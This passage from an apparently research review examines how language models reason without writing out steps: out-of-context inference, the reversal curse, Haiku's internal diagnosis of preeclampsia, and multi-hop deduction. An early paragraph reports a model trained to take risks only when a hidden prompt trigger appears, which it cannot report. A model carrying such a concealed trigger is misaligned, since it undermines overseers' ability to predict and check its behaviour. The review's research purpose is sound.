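Success also depended on how many layers training could change. When the team put LoRA add-ons in every layer, the model almost completely failed to name the hidden cities and functions, but it succeeded with an add-on in one well-chosen layer. With more layers to change, training probably found ways to fit the documents that did not involve the right concept. This is another case where a tighter limit on the solution improved generalisation.

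In a fourth task, the model had to draw a conclusion about its own behaviour. It learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector could produce this conditional behaviour, apparently by changing what the last token attended to. But neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wooldridge, Kraus and colleagues restricted training even further, to only the vectors for new tokens. They taught models facts such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* this way, then tested whether the models accepted *a* < *c*. The models mostly did better than chance, but not consistently. The rest of the network stayed the same, so it must have compared the new tokens using circuits it already had.

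If out-of-context reasoning depends on existing representations, it should fail when they are missing or unusable. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in its original training. The ability to name a hidden function or city repeatedly appeared and vanished from one copy to another, although the model's loss and scores on common benchmarks looked stable. Testing one saved copy may therefore reveal little about the model's abilities a short time earlier or later. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the underlying representations break and recover during training, but they haven't located the representations.

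### Identifying a chatbot from its behaviour

In the tasks above, all the clues came from training. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, put the possible explanations in the training data and the observations in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots:

- Pangolin always replies in German.
- Albatross replies only "yes" or "no", and always chooses the wrong one.
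- Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The descriptions included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The team then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked it to state its name and describe its behaviour. To answer "Pangolin", the model has to recognise the behaviour and recall which chatbot it belongs to. It must do at least part of this while processing the prompt, because the observations appear only there.

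When given one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when given none. It showed no such increase for the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The one success is less impressive because Pangolin was already GPT-4o's most common answer, and German is much easier to notice than a preference for vowels.

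In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already learned the descriptions used as many such words after four rounds as an ordinary one did after seven, perhaps because it had inferred that it was supposed to be Axolotl. But it called itself Axolotl most often after about two rounds, and less and less often as its behaviour came to match the description. Later training may have made it forget the name, so the result is ambiguous.

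Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the Pangolin result. The model might first infer the behaviour ("I reply in German") and then look up the name. Or training might have placed the name and the description close together in the model's activations, so that German text makes the name more likely. To distinguish between these, they suggest asking which chatbot would not have written the replies. A model that infers the behaviour could answer this, but association alone would favour the wrong name.

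### The reversal curse

A model can infer a city from 5,000 distances, yet fail to reverse a fact stated in a single sentence. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the piece, but was right 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked what the person was known for.

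When prompted with a description, a model trained on facts that put the name first gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters all failed this test. Paraphrasing the facts in training didn't help, and neither did including other facts in both orders. But models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

The problem also occurs with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

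Berglund and colleagues suggest that gradient descent fails to store the reverse link because it doesn't account for what will be useful later. Training on "A is B" favors changes that help the model predict B after A. Adding A to the representation of B would help later, but it wouldn't reduce the loss on that sentence.

Some reversals do work, however. Treutlein and colleagues found that models trained only to give a function's output could also work out the input from the output. The constant-vector explanation suggests that once a code name works like "add 14", the model can use what it already knows about subtracting 14. It has no such knowledge about Uriah Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies", because that link is new and arbitrary.

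A true sentence can become false when reversed, as "all dogs are mammals" does. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success as applying the correct inverse relation, such as "wife of" for "husband of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models fail at reversal because they haven't learned these inverse relations. It concludes that they have learned them, and that the main cause of failure is word order in the training text. When training included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in each direction.

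### Attempts to fix reversals

In 2026, several teams reported ways to reduce the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. On facts about fictional celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86.4% on reversed questions and a version of Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0%. But accuracy fell to 0% when the model never had to predict the first name mentioned in a fact. These methods work because they supply the reverse prediction that ordinary training leaves out.

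The models also didn't seem to store the fact as a single unit. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no special relation between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably keep two separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated link. This fits Kumar and colleagues' idea of fractured representations.

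Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got some reversals without training on the reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on three kinds of statement:

1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

Although the second and third statements add no information about who is married to whom, they turn the reversal into the kind of problem that models can solve by out-of-context reasoning. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the training data gives the wife of the first, so the model can infer the wife of the second. It named Bob's wife correctly about 50% of the time, but almost never when trained only on the forward facts. Ma and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a one-layer transformer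 trained this way learns the reverse link.

The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for names three tokens long. The second statement can also teach the model to repeat the name that follows "wife of". The model learned this shortcut much faster than the reversal, and the shortcut leads it to answer, wrongly, that Bob's wife is Bob.

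Models can get around this problem by reasoning in writing. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to search its memory in writing. On questions that it could answer by chaining several facts, it sometimes did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The training also helped with a second set of facts on which it had not practised this kind of reasoning.

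Strict reversals remained hard, but the model found some answers by guessing and checking. Given the description of a record-breaking free-diver, it listed people it remembered, recalled what each was known for and rejected those who didn't fit. Each check went from name to description, the direction in which the model had learned the fact, so it didn't have to reverse anything. This is a simple form of abduction. It fails when the model doesn't list the right name or recalls a description incorrectly. The model still did much worse than one given the facts in its prompt.

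## Diagnosing a patient: the closest look so far at abduction

Medical diagnosis is a standard example of abduction, because a doctor works out which disease would explain the symptoms. It is also the example that researchers have studied most closely inside a language model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Haiku had to complete a sentence by naming the one other symptom to ask about.

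Haiku's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, and Haiku named it only after answering, when explaining its choice. That explanation is weak evidence of how it reached the answer, since Haiku also gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

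Haiku could have reached "visual disturbances" in two ways. It might have gone straight from the words in the prompt to the answer, because medical texts often mention pregnancy, high blood pressure and visual disturbances together. Or it might have identified the disease and then recalled its other symptoms.

### From symptoms to a disease and back

The attribution graph supports the second explanation:

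1. Features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and liver problems become active.
2. Together they activate features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contribute less.
3. Features for biliary disorders, which affect the gallbladder and bile ducts, are active at the same time.
4. The preeclampsia features activate features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two that Haiku is most likely to name.

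To test this, the team inhibited the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders. So the preeclampsia features had influenced the original answer. If inhibiting them had simply damaged the model, it probably wouldn't have produced a sensible question about the other disease.

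Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, take this as evidence that Haiku was not just parroting medical text, since the path to the answer runs through the diagnosis. But they point out that the connections are specific to this disease and so justify trusting the model only on this type of diagnosis in this type of case. The preeclampsia graph contains nothing as general as their contrasting example, a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that helps to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

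Lindsey and colleagues also used the label "preeclampsia features" for different kinds of features, including some that respond mainly to the word itself and others that respond to the condition's symptoms or to any discussion of it. A feature that responds to the symptoms might only summarise the evidence rather than represent a conclusion drawn from it.

### Candidates without a visible comparison

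Haiku's computation fits the first stage of abduction, hypothesis generation, fairly well. The prompt contained no list of diseases, yet the findings activated two candidates. Both are known diseases, so Haiku retrieved its hypotheses, as doctors usually do, rather than inventing them.

The second stage, hypothesis selection, is harder to find. One diagnosis clearly had more influence on the answer than the other, but that could happen without any comparison between them. Suppose the preeclampsia features add 6 points to the score for "visual disturbances", and the biliary features add 4 points to the score for "decreased appetite". The model gives the first answer. If someone inhibits the preeclampsia features, it gives the second. The experiment found the same change, but the network in this example compares only the scores of possible next words, not how well each disease explains the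 findings.

A reasoner who did compare the diseases would consider how much more likely each finding is with one than with the other. Suppose 90% of patients with preeclampsia have blood pressure this high, but only 10% of pregnant women with gallbladder disease do. The reading then multiplies the odds in favour of preeclampsia by nine. If half of the first group and three-quarters of the second have this kind of pain, the pain multiplies those odds by two-thirds. Together, the two findings multiply the odds by six if they are independent within each group.

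Blood pressure contributed more than pain in Haiku's graph, which is consistent with such a comparison. But a model that had only learned a strong association between high blood pressure and preeclampsia would give blood pressure the same weight whatever the rival diagnosis was. The large contribution from pregnancy is also ambiguous. Pregnancy makes preeclampsia possible but isn't explained by it, so its influence looks more like a prior probability than a judgement about which explanation is best.

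Changing the evidence would be a better test of whether the model compares explanations than inhibiting the conclusion. If we added to the prompt that a scan had found gallstones, the gallstones would explain some of the pain, leaving less for preeclampsia to explain. If the model compares explanations, its preeclampsia features should then weaken, even though nothing in the prompt counts directly against preeclampsia.

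### The headache, the fever and the failing heart

Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for three more patients. In one case, a woman had a sudden severe headache at the gym, and Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness. Headache features activated features for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and these promoted "neck". Features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was unlikely.

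Some of the input to those meningitis features came from the haemorrhage features. If Haiku were treating the two diseases as rival explanations, more support for one should usually reduce support for the other. The link looks more like association than competition, though it may only reflect that both diseases cause a stiff neck.

The second patient was a student with a fever, a severe headache, confusion, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Features for neck stiffness activated features for meningitis, which promoted the answer "rash". The preeclampsia case showed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't limited to one disease, though the mechanism may not be the same each time.

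The third case was less clear. A 45-year-old man had been getting more tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles were swollen in the evenings. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active and received input from the swelling and the shortness of breath. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active, but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms.

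Chest pain is a very good symptom to ask about because it is much more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. But that difference might not have influenced Haiku's choice. Features for both diagnoses promoted "chest", as did features for heart problems in general. The danger of acute coronary syndrome might also have influenced the choice. That would be a sensible reason to ask about chest pain, but it concerns what a doctor should rule out first rather than which disease best explains the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph which of these considerations mattered.

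They add that Haiku seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding from this that the model doesn't understand the case. When Haiku adds 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another finds its last digit. Both are heuristics, but together they determine the exact answer. The warning is fair, but nobody has shown that Haiku's medical heuristics correct one another's errors in this way.

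### What later studies add

In their survey of abduction in language models, Salimi and colleagues call its internal mechanisms "largely unexplored". Their open questions include which attention heads generate hypotheses, which evaluate them, and how models compare candidates. More recent work has found medical concepts in many models, but it hasn't answered these questions.

The broadest evidence comes from *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026). They gave 11 open models thousands of hospital discharge summaries and looked for features that correspond to 17 broad categories of disease, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, and found such features in every model. About 80–92% of the time, the best feature for a category in the Qwen models was more active on a summary from that category than on a summary from another category.

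Adding a category's direction to the activations also influenced how a model classified a note. In a more realistic test, it raised the Qwen models' correct diagnoses by 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred cases, so the representations have some causal effect.

This study is much larger than the one on Haiku, but its task is further from abduction. A discharge summary usually states the diagnosis, so a model may not need to infer it. Only two or three of the ten best features for each category responded to a diagnosis on its own, so the features weren't just detecting disease names. But recognising that a patient's notes concern the heart is different from deciding which heart disease explains the symptoms.

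*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps, at a coarser level, where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. It finds that Llama3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Researchers could use this to decide where to look for a comparison between diagnoses, but it doesn't show that the models make one.

A feature's label can also suggest more reasoning than the feature performs. Ma and Liang (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were unusually active when models reasoned. They could activate 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the model and data, by inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning.

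Disease features are different from reasoning features. The intervention on Haiku shows that its preeclampsia features affect the answer, but those features could still respond mainly to words like "pregnant" and "blood pressure". One way to check would be to keep those words in the prompt and make the blood pressure normal. If the features represent the diagnosis, they should then become much less active.

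*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) shows what better evidence that a model weighs hypotheses might look like. Researchers trained a language model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When they edited the belief in its activations, its recommendation changed accordingly. The edit had to cover several tokens and layers, because changing one position in one layer had no effect. In the upper layers, the researchers could still read the belief from the activations, but editing it there no longer changed the recommendation.

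This model was specially trained to update beliefs, so the result doesn't show that Haiku weighs diagnoses in the same way. It isn't clear whether the trained model keeps a running belief or gathers all the evidence at the end and calculates the belief once. Both methods give the same answer, but only the first produces intermediate beliefs that a researcher could find.

### Abductive appearance and stochastic core

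Some philosophers think that it is a mistake to look for abduction in language models at all. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that these models have an abductive appearance but a stochastic core, meaning that they work by probability. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns statistical patterns in text and produces words according to the resulting probabilities.
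2. People wrote much of that text to explain things, so a likely continuation often looks like a good explanation.
3. Real abduction requires more than producing such text. In particular, a reasoner must represent causes and meanings, and must check its hypotheses.
4. Language models don't do this, so they only appear to perform abduction.

For example, someone asks a chatbot why a car won't start on a cold morning. The chatbot suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil and concludes that the battery is more likely. This looks to the user like choosing the best explanation. Floridi and colleagues think the model is following a common pattern in conversations about cars, in which people list some causes and then pick one.

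The first premise is true, but it doesn't rule out abduction. Floridi and colleagues say that a Bayesian network, which links causes to effects by probabilities, can effectively infer the best explanation by finding the most probable disease. Its probabilities may come from data. If that counts as inference to the best explanation, a statistical process can perform it, and whether a particular process does so depends on what it calculates. The randomness in a chatbot's replies doesn't rule out abduction either, because it enters when the system picks a word, after the network has calculated the probabilities.

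The second premise explains where Haiku could have learned about preeclampsia, and the circuit evidence is compatible with it. Learning from doctors' explanations might lead a model to imitate their wording, to connect symptoms with diseases internally, or both.

The evidence does bear on the third and fourth steps. Floridi and colleagues say that language models lack explicit representations of meaning and causality. Haiku had an internal representation of preeclampsia, which the prompt didn't name, and changing that representation changed the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only strings together probable sentences. But it doesn't show that Haiku represents preeclampsia as the cause of the symptoms, since a strong association between them could produce the same graph.

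The claim that models don't check their hypotheses holds up better, because nothing in the graph looks like a check. But Floridi and colleagues sometimes ask for too much, such as when they say that language models don't validate explanations "against reality". A doctor who had only read the same short description couldn't do that either. She could compare the possible diagnoses with the findings she had, but nobody has found Haiku doing this.

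Part of the disagreement is about what "abduction" means. Floridi and colleagues distinguish weak abduction, which only generates plausible hypotheses, from strong abduction, which chooses the best. They say that language models "seem to perform at least weak abduction", but also that the models produce hypotheses without any abductive reasoning. The Haiku case is good evidence for something like weak abduction inside the model, but it does little to resolve their doubts about strong abduction.

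They also argue that a language model isn't aware of what it doesn't know, so it offers an explanation even when it should say it isn't sure. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies partly contradicts this. When they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said it couldn't find a record of such a person. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the team artificially activated the familiar-name features, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random.

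This mechanism fails easily. For example, Haiku wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that other people had written, probably because recognising his name suppressed the "can't answer" features even though Haiku didn't know the answer. The mechanism would give little protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the disease would usually have a familiar name.

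Floridi and colleagues expect models to do worst when the right diagnosis is rare or only weakly associated with the symptoms in the training text. The preeclampsia case can't test this because it is close to a textbook example. Lindsey and colleagues note that real cases are usually much more ambiguous.

### Choosing a diagnosis and coming up with one

Salimi and colleagues tested the two stages of abduction separately on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. Models ranked diseases from a list in one version and had to name possible diseases themselves in the other. The table shows how often the right disease was among a model's top three.

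| Model | Ranking a given list | Naming diseases unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |

The models do better at selection than at generation, which at first seems to be the opposite of what the Haiku graph suggests. But a list makes the task easier in ways that don't involve comparing explanations. If the list had ten diseases, three random choices would include the right one 30% of the time. A model could also do well by checking separately how strongly each disease is associated with the symptoms. The scoring was strict about matching the disease for answers given without a list, which probably widened the gap.

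The models did worse at selection when the clues were scattered through a long story. On one set of murder mysteries, the best model was right 68.0% of the time and people were right 92.1% of the time. On a set of detective puzzles, the best model scored 42.9%, the average person 47%, and the best human solvers more than 80%. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, is no longer current, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

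Abduction is also difficult to score fairly. When models had to supply a fact missing from a logical argument, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on one benchmark and 21.5% on another. Salimi and colleagues think this is partly because several facts could complete an argument in the second benchmark, while answers were scored against a particular one. As with the second bag of white beans, a model can give a good explanation that isn't the expected one.

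### Right answers and written reasoning

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

MAI-DxO succeeds on cases much harder than the preeclampsia prompt. But Mikhail (2025) explains in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* that the system simulates a panel of physicians. It can therefore question and revise a diagnosis over many steps. Its success is evidence that the whole system diagnoses well, but we can learn little from it about whether a language model compares diseases in a single pass.

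In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) looked for signs of consistent reasoning in what models write. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 cases from the same journal under three prompts. Patel used GPT-5.4 to turn each of the 750 written answers into a graph that links the findings a model mentions to the diagnoses they support or count against. Unlike an attribution graph, this kind of graph records only the text.

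On a scale from 0 to 1, the graphs of two models had an average similarity of 0.488 when both got a case right and 0.484 when both got it wrong. Patel concludes that accuracy and the structure of the reasoning are different things. The measure can't show that models reason no better when they are right than when they are wrong.

The reason is in how Patel calculated similarity:

similarity = 0.35 × pattern of links + 0.30 × shared diagnoses + 0.15 × shared findings + 0.10 × shared descriptive terms + 0.10 × share of links that distinguish between diagnoses

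The last item measures how close the two graphs' shares are. Almost any two graphs scored about 0.88 for the pattern of links and 0.98 for this item. If neither graph contained descriptive terms such as "acute-onset", they also scored 1 for those. Two graphs with no diagnosis or finding in common could therefore reach 0.35 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.51, which is higher than the average for two correct diagnoses of the same patient.

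Patel's own checks confirm the problem. The similarity was still 0.466 after the labels in the graphs were shuffled, and shared diagnoses and findings accounted for only about 0.3% of the typical score. The closeness of 0.488 and 0.484 therefore mostly reflects the graphs' common format.

The study mainly tested whether models reason alike about similar cases, as experts are thought to do. Average similarity was 0.475 for cases in the same clinical group and 0.472 for cases in different groups. When Patel counted only clinical content, cases in the same group had slightly more in common, but the overlap was tiny. The groups were mostly based on organ systems, so two cases in the same group, such as patients with different brain diseases, may call for quite different reasoning. Patel also didn't compare the models with doctors, so it isn't clear how much overlap a good diagnostician would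 show.

One prompt asked models to test their leading diagnosis and then defend or change it. This produced about a third more reasoning that distinguished one diagnosis from another, but didn't make the reasoning more consistent across cases. Models can therefore write out the kind of comparison missing from Haiku's graph. But Patel's graphs record only what the models wrote, so they can't show whether those comparisons determined the diagnosis.

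## Chaining facts and premises: deduction and its shortcuts

It is hard to measure how far Haiku's diagnosis departs from an ideal one, since nobody can say exactly how likely preeclampsia is given a headache and one blood pressure reading. Deduction is a useful comparison because its rules are exact, so researchers can count every departure from them as an error. Under these rules, the order of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion is valid, so if reordering them lowers a network's accuracy, the network isn't simply following the rules.

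### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The answer follows from two premises that are not in the prompt: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Haiku might combine these premises, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for this prompt contains both methods:

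1. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
2. Meanwhile, features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together promote "Austin".
4. A direct link also runs from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", without passing through Texas.

The direct link is a shortcut, but it gives the right answer here, so Haiku's output can't show which path matters more. The researchers therefore suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. Haiku's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), both capitals of other states.

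The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. The Dallas features were still active, so their direct link to "Austin" wasn't strong enough to preserve that answer.

The second step also worked for other places. Lindsey and colleagues got "Atlanta" (78%) by inserting features for Georgia, "Victoria" (92%) with those for British Columbia, "Beijing" (66%) with those for China and "Constantinople" (93%) with those for the Byzantine Empire. They had to insert the features four times as strongly for places that weren't US states, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

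This is good evidence that an intermediate conclusion can control the answer. It doesn't show how much each of the two paths contributes in an ordinary run, because the team pushed the Texas features below zero, which may suppress "Austin" instead of just removing support for it. The deduction is also very simple, since the model recalls one stored fact and uses the result to recall the next.

### Some facts chain better than others

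A general rule for chaining facts should work about equally well for any two facts a model knows. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tested this with questions whose subject and answer were unlikely to have appeared together in training, which should rule out direct links like the one from Dallas to Austin. The best models scored 80% for combining the facts when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

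*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing out the steps. They could succeed when one of the two facts came from ordinary training.

One possible reason is that the network has to work out "Texas" before it reaches the layers that look up capitals. If fine-tuning stores the second fact in layers that are too early, the network can recall it when asked directly but can't use it in a chain.

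### Finding a path through a tree

This dependence on layers is easier to see in a small network. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a six-layer transformer that finds paths through branching trees. Each prompt lists a tree's connections and names the starting point (the root) and a goal at the end of a branch. The network has to write the path from root to goal.

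Suppose node 1 leads to 4 and 7, node 4 leads to 9 and 2, and node 7 leads to 3 and 5. The goal is node 2. At node 1, the network must choose between 4 and 7, and neither is next to the word "goal" or marked in any other way. The reliable method is to work backwards from the goal. Node 2 comes from 4, and 4 comes from 1, so the next step is 4.

The team trained the network on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes each. It then gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised them. It finds each next step as follows:

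1. In the first layer, an attention head copies the start of each connection to the position of its end. The position of 2 now also holds "comes from 4". This resembles the first half of an induction circuit.
2. The network copies the goal, 2, to the last position in the prompt.
3. In the second layer, a "deduction head" looks for the connection that ends in 2 and copies its start, 4.
4. In the third layer, another deduction head does the same for 4 and finds 1.

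A deduction head works in the opposite direction from an induction head: given the second item of a pair, it retrieves the first.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a form of patching that checks whether activations are interchangeable when the account predicts they should be. If the head in layer 3 finds the node two steps above the goal, its output should be the same for any two trees that share that node, even if they differ elsewhere. When the team swapped the heads' outputs between such trees, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is stronger evidence than an ablation because it confirms what each head contributes.

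### The depth limit

The network uses its first layer to record the connections, which leaves five layers for climbing the tree. A network with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 steps this way before it has to answer, while the exact rule has no limit on the number of steps.

On longer paths, the network starts climbing from several other nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas, and then joins pieces that overlap. The team calls these positions register tokens. When the researchers replaced the activations there with ones from other trees, performance didn't change on paths of up to four steps, changed minimally at five steps, and changed significantly on longer paths.

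When the path is too long for the network to deduce the answer this way, it partly guesses. The attention heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a sensible heuristic when the goal is far away, because a node with no children must then be a dead end. But it doesn't use the goal's location, and it can't choose between two children that both lead further.

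Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a related limit in GPT-2-style models trained on chains of two, three and four facts. As the chains got longer, the number of layers the models needed grew linearly and the amount of training data grew exponentially. A training curriculum reduced the need for data but didn't remove it. Writing out the steps avoids the depth limit, and *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn the tree task this way.

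Large models also get worse as chains get longer. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, but was at or near chance on four steps. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, so current models may manage longer chains. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

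Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18% when the question was not followed by filler, a list of numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no useful information and add no layers, but they give the network more positions to compute in, much as the commas do in the tree network. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody looked inside Gemini in this test.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table for each step and repeated the tables and the question several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

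### Propositional logic in language models

Propositional logic problems don't require a model to recall facts, because the prompt can contain every premise. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. One example is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is "True".

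The 20,000 problems covered 11 rules of logic. Slightly more than half needed two steps, with an intermediate value to work out first. Each problem had a partner with the opposite answer, usually made by changing one fact. In the example, making B true changes the answer to "False".

The models' scores alone show that they don't apply the rules exactly. When the facts came before the expression, Qwen3-14B got every problem of the type above right, but only 54.1% of those based on contradictions such as "A and ¬A", which is always false. Guessing would give about 50%. The model scored 86.1% on statements like "A or ¬A", which is always true, but only 51.4% when the facts came after the expression.

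Chen and colleagues examined only problems where a model got both versions right, so the four features they describe are features of successful reasoning.

The computation happens in stages. The team took one part of the prompt at a time and replaced its attention and MLP outputs with an average over the whole prompt. This did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the expression, and in late layers for the question. The order was the same in all four models. It also held when the facts came last, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text.

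Information collects at the ends of phrases. The researchers patched activations from the original problem into its partner, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the model back towards the original answer. When the facts came first, the truth values mattered most in early layers, the last token of the expression in middle layers, and the last token of the question in late layers. Most other tokens had almost no effect.

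In the middle layers of the Qwen models, influence moved from a truth value in the facts to a later mention of its variable, as if the network were filling in the variable's value. This effect was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral. Truth values also kept some influence in late layers, and kept more for rules that were harder for the models (*r* = 0.449 on average).

The team sorted attention heads into three roles: marking boundaries between phrases, gathering information within a phrase, and retrieving truth values. They then removed the heads in each role and measured the change in P(right answer) − P(wrong answer). In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, removing 64 retrieval heads lowered this difference by 0.74, compared with 0.72 for 64 gathering heads and 0.39 for 64 boundary heads. Removing random heads raised it by 0.04.

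That comparison confirms on new problems that the chosen heads matter, but it provides little evidence that their assigned roles are right. The team chose the heads because removing them did damage, then assigned roles based on what they attended to. It drew the random heads from those it had not chosen. In Llama, removing any of the three groups had about the same effect, and Mistral did badly even without the random heads.

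The patching results are more convincing, at least for Qwen. Llama and Mistral got both versions right on only 35% to 40% of problems, and random guessing would get 25% right, so many of the answers the team analysed in those models may have been lucky guesses.

The main unexplained step is the deduction itself, where a model computes "or" or "not" from the truth values. The experiments show only when the facts and the expression matter and where the information goes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the MLP layers may do this step, but haven't worked out what those layers compute. A model could apply a general rule there or look up the answer for each combination of truth values, and either would produce the same stages.

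### Arithmetic with the premises in order and out of order

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of the premises affects the method a network learns. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", where the network had to give the last value without writing out the others. Training problems had one to five steps, and all arithmetic was modulo 23. The researchers removed test problems whose intermediate calculations had appeared in training, to prevent the network from answering by recalling those calculations.

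When every problem listed its steps in order, the network solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training data included none that long.

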